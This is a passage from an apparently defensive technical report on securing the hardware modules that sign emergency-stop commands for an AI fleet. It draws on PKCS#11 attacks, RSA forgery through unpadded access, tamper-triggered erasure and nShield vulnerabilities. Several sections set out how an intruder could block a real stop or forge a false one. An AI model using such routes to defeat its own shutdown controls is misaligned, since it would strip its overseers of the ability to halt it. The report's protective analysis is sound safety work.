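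Researchers have also proposed changing the PKCS#11 standard so that a wrapped key carries its attributes with it and nobody can import it with different ones. OASIS, which maintains the standard, had not adopted this change by 2021, despite several requests.

### Bank modules and the IBM 4758

Attacks of this kind are older than PKCS#11. Longley and Rigby described the first in the early 1990s. They did not name the device, which later turned out to be an Eracom module for the cash-machine network.

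Ross Anderson then found a weakness in how a Visa module loaded keys. Banks often load an important key in parts, so that no single employee knows all of it. The Visa module combined the parts with exclusive-or, which gives zero when both inputs are the same. An employee could enter one part twice to create a key of all zeros, and the module would then encrypt other keys under it.

The IBM 4758 was the first module to earn Level 4, the highest level in the US standard of the time, but attacks got past its banking software without breaching the enclosure. The software recorded a key's role by mixing a code into the transport key that encrypted it. Mike Bond showed that an employee responsible for one part of the transport key could alter that part to replace one code with another. The module would then accept a key for computing customers' PINs as an ordinary data key, which the employee could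 use to calculate PINs.

Richard Clayton and Bond later developed a practical version of another attack on the 4758. The module still supported DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys, and generated many such keys on request. An attacker could encrypt the same test message under each key and then search for any one of them. With 65,536 keys, for example, finding one takes about 1/65,536 as many guesses as finding a particular key. Clayton and Bond collected their data in a session of about ten minutes and ran the search on a programmable circuit board that cost about $1,000. They could then use the recovered key to extract stronger ones.

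Bond's and Anderson's attacks relied on permission to load part of a key. An operator who generates the stop key inside the module never needs to load it in parts, so no account on that module should have this permission. The 4758 also shows that old functions kept for compatibility can be dangerous.

### Programs that search for attacks

A module may accept dozens of commands and hold many keys with different permissions, so there are too many combinations to check by hand. Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel automated the search in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010). Their program, Tookan, queries a device for the functions it supports and builds a mathematical model from the results. A model checker, which explores the states a system can reach, then searches for a sequence of commands that reveals a protected key. Tookan runs that sequence on the device, because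 an attack that works in the simplified model may fail on the real device.

Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial security tokens, small devices that hold keys and accept PKCS#11 commands. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight resisted attack but had severely restricted functions. Although this is a poor result for general-purpose products, it is encouraging for a stop key, which needs hardly any functions.

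Biehl and Künnemann (2024) extended the method to other interfaces in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols. The user describes each command as a rule, such as "if the attacker knows a key and a message, the attacker can know the encrypted message", and ProVerif works out whether the rules let the attacker learn a protected key. Biehl and Künnemann attached a fragment of code to each rule, so that an attack that ProVerif finds automatically becomes a working program.

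Their introductory example is a simplified YubiHSM2, a small module that plugs into a USB port. The model has five rules. Two let the attacker encrypt and decrypt keys outside the device, two let the device export and import wrapped keys, and one lets a user store a wrapping key from outside. The attacker starts with one key of their own, and the device holds a protected key marked as exportable. The attacker can store their own key on the device as a wrapping key, have the protected key exported under it, and decrypt the result. The export rule applies only to exportable keys, so in this model removing that mark closes the attacker's only route to the protected key.

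Biehl and Künnemann also applied the method to PKCS#11 and to the Web Cryptography API, which gives web pages access to a browser's cryptographic functions. The generated programs worked in all their experiments. Finding an attack never took more than five minutes and usually took seconds. Some known attacks on PKCS#11 combine six commands and three keys with different permissions, so a ready-made attack fails if the keys are set up slightly differently. The method instead generates an attack to fit the keys present.

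An intruder with a suitable model therefore needs little expertise in PKCS#11 to find a flaw in one operator's settings. The operator can run the same search before the stop key goes into service and again whenever someone adds a key or changes a permission. A search that finds no flaw is reassuring only to the extent that the model matches the module. Manufacturers' own commands are often undocumented, so the model may omit them, and it would not include memory errors in the firmware.

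### What the verified configuration guarantees

Each rule in Focardi and Luccio's verified configuration, from the previous section, blocks a known attack. Clulow's attack fails if the wrapping key cannot decrypt data. If the key cannot encrypt data either, an attacker cannot use it to insert a key they already know. The configuration also requires key managers to generate wrapping keys inside the module and make them non-extractable, because an imported key may exist elsewhere with other permissions, and an exported key may be re-imported with new ones.

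The proof covers any number of users, keys and sessions, and it allows attributes to change during use, which most earlier proofs did not. It depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker has not taken over the accounts of the security officer or the key managers.
- Only the user who created a key can change its attributes, although others may use it. Focardi and Luccio found that AWS CloudHSM, Amazon's rented modules, meets this condition.
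- The cryptography is perfect, so nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without its key.

The proof also covers only the secrecy of keys, so it does not show that the stop key will be available when the operator needs it.

If a stop key has been non-extractable since its creation, it needs little of this configuration, because mistakes with wrapping keys cannot expose it. The full configuration is useful mainly to an operator who has to keep the stop key extractable, since a mistake by any key manager could then expose it.

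### Restricting a stop key to one purpose

A module for a stop key serves one small program that submits a command and receives a signature, so the operator can refuse nearly all other requests. A general-purpose module can't be restricted as tightly because it has to serve programs that its owner has not yet chosen.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The key may sign, but not decrypt, wrap, unwrap or derive other keys | Attacks that need a key with two roles | Nothing, if no other program uses the key |
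| The key is non-extractable from its creation | Standard wrapping of the stop key | Backup needs the maker's own system or a second key |
| Nobody can modify the key's attributes | Adding a permission later | A mistake at creation means starting again with a new key |
| The key accepts one signing mechanism | Use of weak or unpadded signing | A change of mechanism needs a new key |
| The signing host's account can use the key but does not own it | Changes to the key by an intruder on the host | Maintenance needs another account |
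| The module holds no unrelated keys | Access through some other program's account | The operator has to pay for a dedicated module or partition |

In PKCS#11, a mechanism is an algorithm together with its details, such as the padding and the hash function. The "allowed mechanisms" attribute lists the mechanisms that a key can be used with. Modules differ in their support for this attribute, so the operator should create a test key with the same settings, request a mechanism that isn't on the list, and confirm that the module rejects the request.

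Some makers also let the owner disable whole commands. Focardi and Luccio object that this makes programs harder to move between modules, and that customers who rent cloud modules usually can't do it. Portability matters little for a single program that only signs. On a rented module, the operator has to rely on the key's attributes and on separate accounts.

### How temporary access to RSA became a lasting ability to sign

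The choice of mechanism matters most with RSA. An RSA public key consists of a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d, which reverses the effect of e. To sign a number m, the module computes s = m^d mod n, the remainder when m^d is divided by n. A receiver checks that s^e mod n equals m. In unpadded RSA, also called raw or textbook RSA, the module applies the signing formula to any number the host supplies.

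Unpadded RSA signatures are dangerous because multiplying the signatures on two messages, modulo n, gives a valid signature on the product of the messages. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 7 is 28. Multiplying them gives 812, which leaves a remainder of 20 after division by 33. The result, 20, is a valid signature on 14, because 20^3 = 8,000 leaves a remainder of 14, and computing it from the other two signatures did not require the private key.

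An attacker with signatures on many small numbers can therefore sign any product of those numbers. A real stop command is turned into a number hundreds of digits long, which is almost never such a product. Joux, Naccache and Thomé (2007), in *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring*, found a way around this by adapting the number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. With enough signatures on numbers of their choice, an attacker can forge further signatures with less work than factoring n, and without learning the primes or the private key.

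Researchers from the University of California San Diego and Inria in Nancy, France, demonstrated the method at a realistic size in September 2026. They obtained their answers from Thales Luna modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The attack took about 2^32 (4.3 billion) requests for a 1,024-bit key, according to press reports. The computation then took about 1,380 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), spread over five months on a university cluster. The researchers could then forge signatures without the module.

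Factoring the same key would have taken 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, according to the Russian magazine Хакер. The researchers used no graphics processors, and one of them, Nadia Heninger, expects that using them and AI tools would "almost certainly" further reduce the resources needed.

Cryptographers express the strength of a key in bits. A strength of 65 bits means that the best attack takes about 2^65 operations. Tom's Hardware gives these estimates:

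| RSA key length | Strength against factoring | Strength against forgery with unpadded access |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 80 | 65 |
| 2,048 bits | 112 | 90 |
| 3,072 bits | 128 | 105 |
| 4,096 bits | 144 | 119 |

These figures are rough. For a 1,024-bit key, a fall from 80 to 65 bits of security would mean that forgery takes about 33,000 times less computation than factoring, but the reported core-years put the difference at only 360 to 720 times. If the computation required rises in line with the table, forgery under a 2,048-bit key would take about 46 billion core-years, so the immediate danger is to 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete. But even the 4,096-bit key falls below the minimum of 128 bits of security that Хакер attributes to American and European agencies.

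As of early October 2026, the paper had not completed peer review. Karsten Nohl, a cryptographer quoted by Хакер, said it would be a conceptual breakthrough if reviewers confirmed it. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, is less impressed. In Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), he notes that the idea dates from 2007, that only the implementation is new, and that the attack does not recover the private key. He seems right about the theory, but the implementation matters more to somebody who runs a module, because it shows that a commercial device will return the answers the attack needs.

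### Padding, and which program applies it

The two standard RSA signature schemes, PKCS#1 v1.5 and PSS, do not give an attacker the necessary access. In both, the signer hashes the message and puts the hash into a prescribed format before applying the private key, so the attacker can choose the message but not the number the key is applied to. Хакер reports that the researchers consider the attack impractical against these schemes.

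The module itself has to enforce the padding. If it also performs unpadded operations with the stop key, an attacker can use the results to forge a signature on a correctly padded stop command, and every receiver will accept it. PKCS#11 lists the unpadded operation as the "X.509 (raw)" mechanism, which an administrator could easily mistake for a certificate function. The operator should make sure that this mechanism is disabled for the stop key.

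Decryption needs the same precaution, because RSA uses the same formula to decrypt a message as to sign one. Unpadded decryption with a key therefore gives the same result as unpadded signing. A stop key that may only sign, and only with padding, cannot be used for either operation.

Many modules also offer PKCS#1 v1.5 in a form that leaves the hashing to the signing host. The host is supposed to send a hash for the module to pad and sign, but an intruder on the host can send any short string instead. The module then signs a fixed pattern plus a small number of the intruder's choice, and Joux and colleagues designed their method for numbers of that form. It is unclear whether this attack is practical. An operator can avoid this risk by allowing only the version in which the module does the hashing. Stop commands are short, so sending the whole command to the module adds almost no overhead.

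These settings have to be right from the start. If a key accepted unpadded requests for its first six months, an attacker can still use answers collected during that time after the operator disables the mechanism. PKCS#11's never-extractable attribute records whether a key has ever been extractable, but no similar attribute records which mechanisms a key accepted in the past. An operator who can't establish which mechanisms an RSA stop key has accepted should replace the key.

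Avoiding RSA is simpler for a new key. ECDSA and Ed25519 signatures lack this multiplicative property, and Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* recommends moving to one of them in the medium term. ML-DSA would also remove the quantum threat described in the previous section.

Rumours in November 2026 added a more speculative reason. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had a fast algorithm for factoring. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Neither company had announced such an algorithm when the report was published. If one existed and were fast enough in practice, an attacker could compute an RSA private key from the public key alone, and no setting in the module would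 prevent this.

### Why rare signing makes the attack visible

The illustrative operator's module produces 1,000 signatures a second, so an intruder who used its full capacity would need almost 50 days to collect 2^32 of them. With a module ten times as fast, the intruder would need five days.

Attacks on longer keys appear to need many more requests. Хакер reports that an attack on Privacy Pass, a system that lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing their identity, would take about 2^43 requests. Apple and Cloudflare both use the system, and Heninger compares the number to Cloudflare's daily traffic. The magazine does not give the key length, but the Privacy Pass standard specifies 2,048-bit RSA keys. At 1,000 signatures a second, 2^43 requests would take about 279 years.

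A stop key normally signs so rarely that anyone counting its signatures would immediately notice an attacker collecting them. It signs 12 times a year if each monthly drill uses one fleet-wide command, or 120,000 times if every server needs a signature on its own nonce. An intruder who spread 2^32 requests over ten years would add about 430 million a year, or 14 every second.

The count has to come from the module, because an intruder on the signing host can alter the host's records. Many modules can keep such a count or an audit log, which staff can compare with the written record of drills. An automatic daily reading is better than a monthly one, because in 30 days an intruder making 1,000 requests a second would already have 60 percent of the 2^32 answers. The alarm should go to people who do not administer the signing host.

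Even one unexplained signature deserves investigation, because it may belong to a stop command that an intruder has dated months ahead and is keeping for later. If somebody notices the extra signature in time, the operator can make the command worthless by having the receivers reject its counter value or by replacing the key. For a stop key, the signature counter is more likely to be useful against this attack than against RSA forgery, because this attack requires only one request and no computing cluster.

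Counting signatures to detect misuse is harder in a lease design, where the module signs all day. With Petrie's scattered blocks, the illustrative fleet needed about 1,850 signatures a second from two modules that can together produce 2,000. If both modules held the same 1,024-bit RSA key and accepted unpadded requests, an intruder could collect 2^32 answers in about 331 days from the spare capacity alone. A rough look at the traffic might not reveal this, so the operator would have to compare the number of signatures with the number of licences the chips received.

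The form of the stop command also affects what a forger can do with the module's answers. According to press reports, a later forgery under the 1,024-bit key takes about 180 core-years, or almost a week on 10,000 cores. If each receiver issues a fresh nonce and accepts it for only a minute, the forger cannot finish in time. If the command contains only a date and a counter value, the forger can choose those values in advance and prepare the false stop ahead of time.

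### Commands that can block a real stop

Research on module interfaces has concentrated on stealing keys. An intruder who wants to keep an AI system running can instead delete the emergency-stop key, which is easier because PKCS#11 includes a command for it. A new key's "destroyable" attribute is true by default. If the module supports it, the operator can set this attribute to false when creating the key. Alternatively, the operator can choose a module that lets only a key's owner delete it, and give the signing host a different account. Both precautions also slow the operator down when destroying a key that may have been stolen, so the operator should make sure that receivers can be told to reject the public key.

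An intruder can also permanently disable a key that can sign only a limited number of times by using up its signatures. The LMS key described in the previous section has about 1.05 million. If a module could produce 1,000 LMS signatures a second, an intruder could use them all in less than 18 minutes by repeatedly requesting signatures on harmless test messages. A limit of one signature a second would extend this to 12 days, long enough for a daily count of signatures used to reveal the attack. The limit would make no difference to a single fleet-wide command, but signing separately for 10,000 servers would take almost three hours.

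Some modules let the owner set a maximum number of signatures for an ordinary key. This limits how many RSA answers an intruder can collect, but with a maximum of 1,000, the intruder could disable the stop key in one second by using up its signatures. An alarm at that number is safer than a hard limit because it alerts the operator and leaves them able to stop the fleet.

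## Tamper detection, key erasure and the limits of certification

Restricting a module's commands does not protect it from somebody who can open its case, attach probes to its circuits or carry it away. Makers guard against these attacks in several ways. The choice of method matters for a stop key because some methods protect the key by destroying it.

Tamper resistance makes the inside of the module hard to reach, for example with epoxy resin poured over the circuits. Tamper evidence, such as a holographic seal, makes it hard to get inside without leaving a mark, but somebody has to check for the mark. Tamper response works without inspection because sensors detect an attack and the module locks itself or erases its keys.

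These protections vary even within one product line. According to *Physical Security*, a chapter of Entrust's nShield security manual, the nShield Edge has resin and a seal but no tamper response. The Solo XC and 5s server cards also have sensors and erase secrets when the sensors trip. A false tamper alarm can't erase a stop key in an Edge, but its owner depends on somebody checking the seal often enough to notice a break-in. Entrust's *nShield Connect/5c Physical Security Checklist* (2022) lists what to look for on the larger networked models, including cuts or tears in the seal, a lid not flush with the case, and objects pushed through the vents.

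### Sensors, meshes and batteries

The simplest tamper sensor is a switch under the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) gives the example of the module behind Amazon's key management service, which has a hard metal case with a removable cover. Once the switch has tripped, the module erases its keys when it powers on or off. A lid switch can't detect a drill coming through the side, so the IBM module in the same paper has a mesh to detect drilling. It also has voltage and temperature sensors.

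A mesh is a dense layer of fine conductive tracks around the electronics. The module constantly measures their electrical resistance, which changes if a drill breaks a track or connects two of them. The temperature sensor is useful because very cold memory chips keep their contents long enough after losing power for an attacker to read them. The voltage sensor detects sudden changes in the power supply, which can make a processor skip a security check.

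All this measuring takes electricity, so the module needs a battery for when it is unplugged. In a common design, the battery also preserves a 32-byte master key, held in memory that goes blank without power. The module encrypts everything else under that key. Erasing the key takes almost no time and makes the rest unreadable. If the battery runs out while the module is unplugged, the module can no longer detect an attack and loses the master key.

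Some researchers want to do without the battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh that works as a physical unclonable function, a component whose tiny manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint. When the module starts, it measures the mesh's capacitance and uses the result to compute the key that decrypts all its other keys. If somebody has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change and the module cannot recover its keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this approach for enclosures around AI chips, partly because it protects the chips while they are switched off.

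Ordinary changes in the environment also affect the capacitance, so the enclosure has to tolerate summer heat while still detecting a thin drill. For a stop key, this design would remove the danger of a flat battery, but if the tolerance is set wrongly, an undamaged module could be unable to recover its own keys.

### What a module does when a sensor trips

The Solo XC and the 5s react to abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and the failure of a sensor. The Solo XC also reacts to a low battery. According to Entrust's security manual, the card then goes through these steps:

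1. It erases all the secrets it holds unencrypted.
2. It enters an error state.
3. It flashes a light in a pattern that identifies the cause.

The owner should then examine the card and its surroundings. If the cause is harmless and the owner's security policy allows it, the owner can restart the card, but the alarm will return if the cause is still present. If nobody can find the cause, Entrust requires the owner to destroy the card or send it back for destruction, so the operator loses the module even if nobody attacked it.

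If the Solo XC's battery fails or somebody removes it while the card is unplugged, the card erases its secrets only when it next receives mains power. A card too broken to start never erases them, so a discarded module that seems dead may still hold a readable key. Entrust therefore tells owners to wait for the pattern that confirms the erasure, and to destroy the card physically if it doesn't appear.

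Thales' Luna 7 modules respond more mildly by default. Most of the events that Thales' *Security in Operation* lists as tampering lock the module without erasing the stop key. Turning on "Decommission on Tamper", which is off by default, makes the module erase its contents after any tamper event. "Controlled Tamper Recovery", which is on by default, keeps the module locked until its security officer clears the event. If both settings are off, the module only issues a warning, and Thales advises against that. A flat battery erases the keys whatever the settings.

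| Event | Module | Effect on the keys | What the operator needs to sign again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened, card removed, or temperature or voltage out of range | Luna 7, default settings | The keys stay, but the module locks | The security officer clears the event, and the module may need a reset |
| The same events | Luna 7 with "Decommission on Tamper" on | The module erases them | The staff rebuild the module's contents from a backup |
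| Battery flat or removed | Luna 7, any settings | The module erases them | The same, after replacing the battery |
| Temperature, voltage or sensor fault | nShield Solo XC or 5s | The card erases unencrypted secrets | A harmless explanation and a restart |
| Lid opened | nShield Connect XC or 5c | The unit returns to its factory state | A quorum of administrator cards and the stored key files |

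Locking can still delay a stop. Luna modules that use physical tokens for login can store the login so that a program can sign without anybody present. A tamper event erases the stored login, and the token holders have to log in again. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes an appliance that depends on such a module and, after a tamper event, stays down until somebody presents the right token.

A tamper event also resets the circuit that connects a Luna card to its server, so at first the server may report only that it has lost contact with the card. Staff have to reboot the module before they can see the cause, and even then the usual commands show only the last event. They need a separate diagnostic program to see earlier events, such as a cooling failure that happened before a technician opened the case.

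### How erasure can block a stop

Erasing the key keeps a thief from signing a false stop, but the operator can no longer sign a real one with that module. An intruder who wants to block a stop can therefore set off the tamper response instead of stealing or deleting the key.

Opening the lid of an nShield Connect is enough to erase its keys. A Luna 7 on its default settings is harder to erase, but removing its battery will still do it. An attacker who controlled the building's cooling system could perhaps erase a module without entering the room, by overheating it until its temperature sensor tripped. The damage is worst if both of an operator's modules share a room or a cooling system.

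Accidents can have the same result. In the nShield Connect XC and 5c, the batteries that power the tamper sensors are in the same removable tray as the fans. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a technician who puts the unit on standby can take as long as necessary to replace the tray. If the mains is disconnected instead, the technician has one hour before the unit registers a tamper event. Vibration and replacing a power supply do not trigger a tamper event. Moving a Luna card to another server counts as tampering because it involves removing the card.

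Batteries are a particular problem for stored spares. The earlier advice for receivers with fixed public keys was to store spare modules, each with its own key, perhaps for more than a decade. Entrust guarantees its batteries for only three years, whether the module is in use or on a shelf. A spare Luna would lose its key when its battery ran out. If that was an LMS key, there would be no backup, because NIST bans exporting LMS keys. An nShield Connect displays its low-battery warning only when connected to the mains, so an unplugged spare would give no warning. Spares that hold keys should therefore stay plugged in at a guarded site, with regular checks, or the operator should replace their batteries on a fixed schedule.

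Certificate authorities have faced a similar loss. Gutmann (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, passed on a German news report that the root key for the country's electronic health cards had been in a module that failed. The account is second-hand and doesn't give a cause, but if it is accurate, the authority could no longer issue new certificates or revoke old ones. In a reply on the same mailing list, also titled *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, de Weger (2009) wrote that distributing a new key would be a costly nuisance but not a security problem. The inability to sign revocations was more serious, because the authority would need some other way to withdraw certificates. A revocation resembles a stop command because it is also meant to make other computers stop doing something they would otherwise continue.

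Tamper detection in the hardware that receives stop commands can halt the AI system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an enclosure that disables the AI accelerator inside it when it detects tampering. A false alarm there stops one accelerator, whereas the tamper response in the module that signs stop commands can leave the whole fleet running without a working stop if it triggers by mistake.

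### Locking, spares, alarms and practice

For a stop key in a guarded data centre, a module that locks is generally better than one that erases itself. An alarm there is much more likely to come from overheating than from a thief drilling into the module, and a locked module can return to service once its security officer arrives. The argument for erasure is stronger at an unstaffed site, where a thief could take the module away and work on it for months. If a locked module disappears, the operator should have the receivers reject its public key immediately, without waiting to find out whether the thief can open it.

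The operator should choose these settings before creating the stop key, because Thales warns that changing certain policies destroys everything in the module's partitions, the sections that hold users' keys. Zeroizing the module on command, resetting it to factory settings or returning it to earlier firmware has the same effect. Only a few people should be allowed to do any of these things, and none of them should be able to do so on both modules.

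A second module at another site, with its own key, can sign while staff investigate the first, so nobody is under pressure to restart a module that an intruder may have tampered with.

Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* shows that a Luna module raises an alarm when it is locked after tampering and when it is in transport mode, a shipping state in which it accepts very few commands. The server raises another alarm if it loses contact with the card. The operator should send these alarms to the people on call, because otherwise nobody may notice a problem until the next drill.

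Restoring an erased module takes several people and credentials. A Luna owner has to fix the cause, clear the event, recreate the partition, set up its roles again and restore the key from backup. If the module also erased its security officer's account, someone has to recreate it. An nShield owner has to gather the holders of the administrator cards. Staff should practise on a spare, so that a mistake does not leave them without a working module. The exercise will probably also show whether any cardholders have left the company. It is complete only when a receiver has accepted a test command signed with the restored key.

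Some owners keep a backup that doesn't depend on a module. Schiller (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, described how his team protected the root key for a certificate system serving American universities. The team created the key outside a module, loaded it into two modules, and split it into five shares, any three of which could rebuild it. Five people each held a share on CD. Each share was small enough that thousands of copies fitted on a CD, along with the program for combining the shares.

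This method has the drawbacks of any key created outside a module, and three dishonest holders could also sign a false stop without a module. For most operators, a second module with a second key is safer. But if the receivers can store only one public key and nobody can change it, losing the private key would permanently disable the stop command, so a divided backup may be worth the added risk of theft.

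### What the four certification levels require

FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), covers eleven areas, including physical security, user authentication, firmware security and self-tests. It relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for its technical detail. *Physical Security* (2024), part of the chipmaker AMD's guide to FIPS 140-3, summarizes the physical requirements. Each security level includes the physical requirements of the levels below it.

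| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and an enclosure or coating that hides the circuits from view |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, detection and response when somebody opens a cover or door, resistance to probing through openings, and individually identifiable seals |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against faults that an attacker induces |

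At Level 3, the maker also has to deal with abnormal temperatures and voltages, either by building in a protective reaction or by having a laboratory test whether such conditions compromise the module's security. Level 4 requires the built-in reaction. When a Level 3 module detects tampering, it should immediately erase all its unprotected secrets. This requirement doesn't cover keys that the module has encrypted, so a module can comply without destroying every key it stores.

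Most of the modules in this report are at Level 3. ExecutiveBiz lists Thales' Luna T-Series at this level, and Yubico announced the same level for the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a version of the small USB module that Biehl and Künnemann used as an example. Entrust's networked nShield units contain a Level 3 module. Level 4 devices are rare, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four on sale in mid-2025, from IBM and Private Machines.

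A higher level is not always better for a stop key. Level 4 makes theft harder, but its sensor covers the whole enclosure and can raise a false alarm anywhere on it. According to the same paper, neither IBM nor Private Machines publishes much about its tamper protection, so a buyer will find it hard to judge how often false alarms might occur. Level 4 also requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, while Level 3 requires only that the module identify each user individually, according to a table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). The additional proof makes impersonation harder, but an approver could also lose it.

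A laboratory checks that the module can erase its keys, but none of the eleven areas covers whether anyone can restore them so that the owner can sign again after a false alarm. The standard also requires a module to stop working if it fails a self-test, which could also block an emergency stop.

### The nShield appliance that could be opened without a trace

A certificate applies only to what lies inside the module's formal boundary, which may be smaller than the box the operator buys. An nShield Connect is a networked appliance with its own case, power supplies and management board, and a smaller card inside it holds the keys in use. Entrust's manual places the Level 3 boundary at that card, so the lid switches and the holographic seal on the outer case are outside it.

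Researchers at Google reported several weaknesses in the nShield Connect XC, 5c and HSMi to Entrust, which published an advisory on 28 August 2025. The details became public on 2 December 2025 as a series of CVEs, the numbered entries used to identify security flaws. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-59693* links them to Google's public collection of its security research.

A person with physical access could open the appliance without leaving evidence and gain privileged access to its management board, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds that such a person could make lasting changes to the board's firmware and influence how the appliance starts. NVD's *CVE-2025-59696 Detail* reports that they could also alter or erase the record of tamper events. An intact seal and an empty tamper log therefore do not prove that an appliance without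 the fix has never been opened.

Entrust replied in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) that the testers had reached the appliance but not the module inside it or the keys. An attacker would need physical access and time, and Entrust knew of no attack on a customer. It also pointed out that customers are supposed to keep these units in secure rooms. Entrust issued a software update and installed it on new units before shipping them.

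Entrust's reply is reassuring about theft of the stop key, but it covers only the secrecy and integrity of the keys. Requests from the signing host must pass through the appliance to reach the inner module, so an intruder who controlled the appliance could presumably block a stop by discarding them, without compromising the key. Whether the intruder could also obtain a false stop would depend on how the operator had restricted the key. If the inner module required several people to present cards, control of the appliance alone should not be enough.

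*CVE-2025-59695*, listed on releasealert.dev, describes an attack that does not require physical presence. A user with full administrator rights on the appliance can replace the management board's firmware without further authentication. An attacker would first have to gain those rights, but could then leave changes on the board that might survive a reinstallation of the appliance's main software.

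The weaknesses are fixed in version 13.6.12, for customers on the long-term support line, and in version 13.9.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), from the Spanish government's cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 13.6.12 as affected, along with those from 13.7.3 up to 13.9.0. The NVD entries also list 13.7, so it is safest to treat every version from 13.7 onward but before 13.9.0 as vulnerable. Updating does not show whether anyone exploited the weaknesses earlier. If someone else had possession of a unit before its update, the operator should follow Entrust's guidance on confirming that the appliance is sound before trusting it with a stop key.

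The official severity score for CVE-2025-59693, 9.8 out of 10, is misleading. It lists the attack vector as "network", which normally means that the flaw can be exploited remotely, but according to the flaw's description, the attacker must be physically close. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-59693* shows that both NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assigned this score. Changing only the attack vector to "physical" in the published formula reduces it to 6.8. Many companies use these scores to decide what to fix first, so an operator might rush to update a locked-up module before repairing a system that is exposed to the internet.

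A related entry, CVE-2025-59703, is also listed with a network attack vector, although the flaw requires physical access. Its score of 9.1 includes no effect on availability, yet anyone who can open an appliance can disable it. Operators of a stop key can't tell from the score whether the flaw could cause a false stop or block a real one, so they should work that out from the description.

### What a certificate covers and how long it lasts

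A certificate applies to one module with a particular firmware version and configuration. If the owner installs other firmware or switches on an unapproved function, the device no longer matches what the laboratory tested. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an essay on an independent blog, claims that most installations drift from their certified configuration within months without anybody noticing. It also repeats a remark by a module maker's sales engineer that more than 90 percent of customers who buy certified modules turn the certified mode off. That is only an anecdote, but an operator can easily check its own module.

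The official records state some of these limits. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library that a receiver could use to verify signatures. Its overall level is 1, and physical security does not apply. The certificate holds only "when operated in approved mode", and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. Hurst points out that running a certified library on an operating system the laboratory did not test takes it outside the tested configuration, even where the rules allow the maker to vouch for it.

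Certified products can also contain serious flaws, and in one case the certification requirements led to the flaw. According to 808bits, in 2019 the mandatory self-tests in some YubiKey FIPS security keys left predictable data at start-up in the memory meant to hold random numbers. Up to 80 bits of the 256-bit random number in an ECDSA signature could then be predictable, enough to make recovering the private key practical. The ordinary version did not have this flaw. Yubico replaced the affected keys, but could ship the replacements only after NIST had certified the new firmware. An operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate.

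Certificates also expire. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026. Until then, according to NIST, federal agencies could use those modules in new systems. Agencies should no longer include them in new purchases. This rule does not bind private AI companies, but their customers or insurers may insist on a current certificate.

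A module did not become easier to open when its certificate moved to the list on 22 September, and moving a stop key in a hurry could do more harm than leaving it where it is. But replacing the module later may be harder. If the operator needs a second unit and can buy only a newer model, it should confirm before ordering that the old module can clone its key to the new one.

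## Firmware flaws and the decision to update

Firmware is the software built into a module. It checks PINs and approvals, enforces the attributes of each key, computes signatures and carries out most of the other protections covered so far. A firmware bug can therefore defeat protections that the operator configured correctly.

A module's firmware can be large, which leaves more room for mistakes. In *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!*, Bédrune and Campana (2019) examined a module for Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. The module ran a small version of Linux with a kernel from 2009, and a single program with full system privileges did nearly all the work. PKCS#11 has about 70 functions, but this module supported 250 mechanisms and 133 kinds of attribute, and it had to interpret all of them correctly even when the sender was hostile.

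### Who can replace the firmware

A module accepts new firmware much as a receiver accepts a stop command. The maker signs the firmware file with a private key. The operator's administrator logs in to the module and sends it the file, and the module checks the signature with a public key that the maker built in. If the signature is valid, the module stores the new firmware and restarts.

Somebody who had the maker's signing key and could also log in as the module's administrator could therefore install firmware that reveals the stop key or ignores the rule requiring three approvers. The operator can protect the administrator's login but has to trust the maker with the signing key. In *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, Surdhar (2019) writes that Entrust alone owns its firmware keys and keeps them in offline modules. Surdhar was Entrust's chief security officer, so this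 is the company's own account. A buyer can ask any maker how many employees must approve a firmware signature and whether the module can install an update without the administrator's login.

With modules from two makers, a bad update from one maker would still leave the other module able to sign. But if the receivers accept a signature from either module, corrupt firmware in one of them is enough to cause a false stop.

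Old firmware is also a danger, because the maker's signature on it remains valid after a flaw is discovered. An attacker could reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw. Surdhar writes that Entrust's modules block a return to versions with reported vulnerabilities. But an operator who finds a serious fault in a new version may then be unable to go back and have to wait for the maker to correct it.

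### Memory errors behind the command interface

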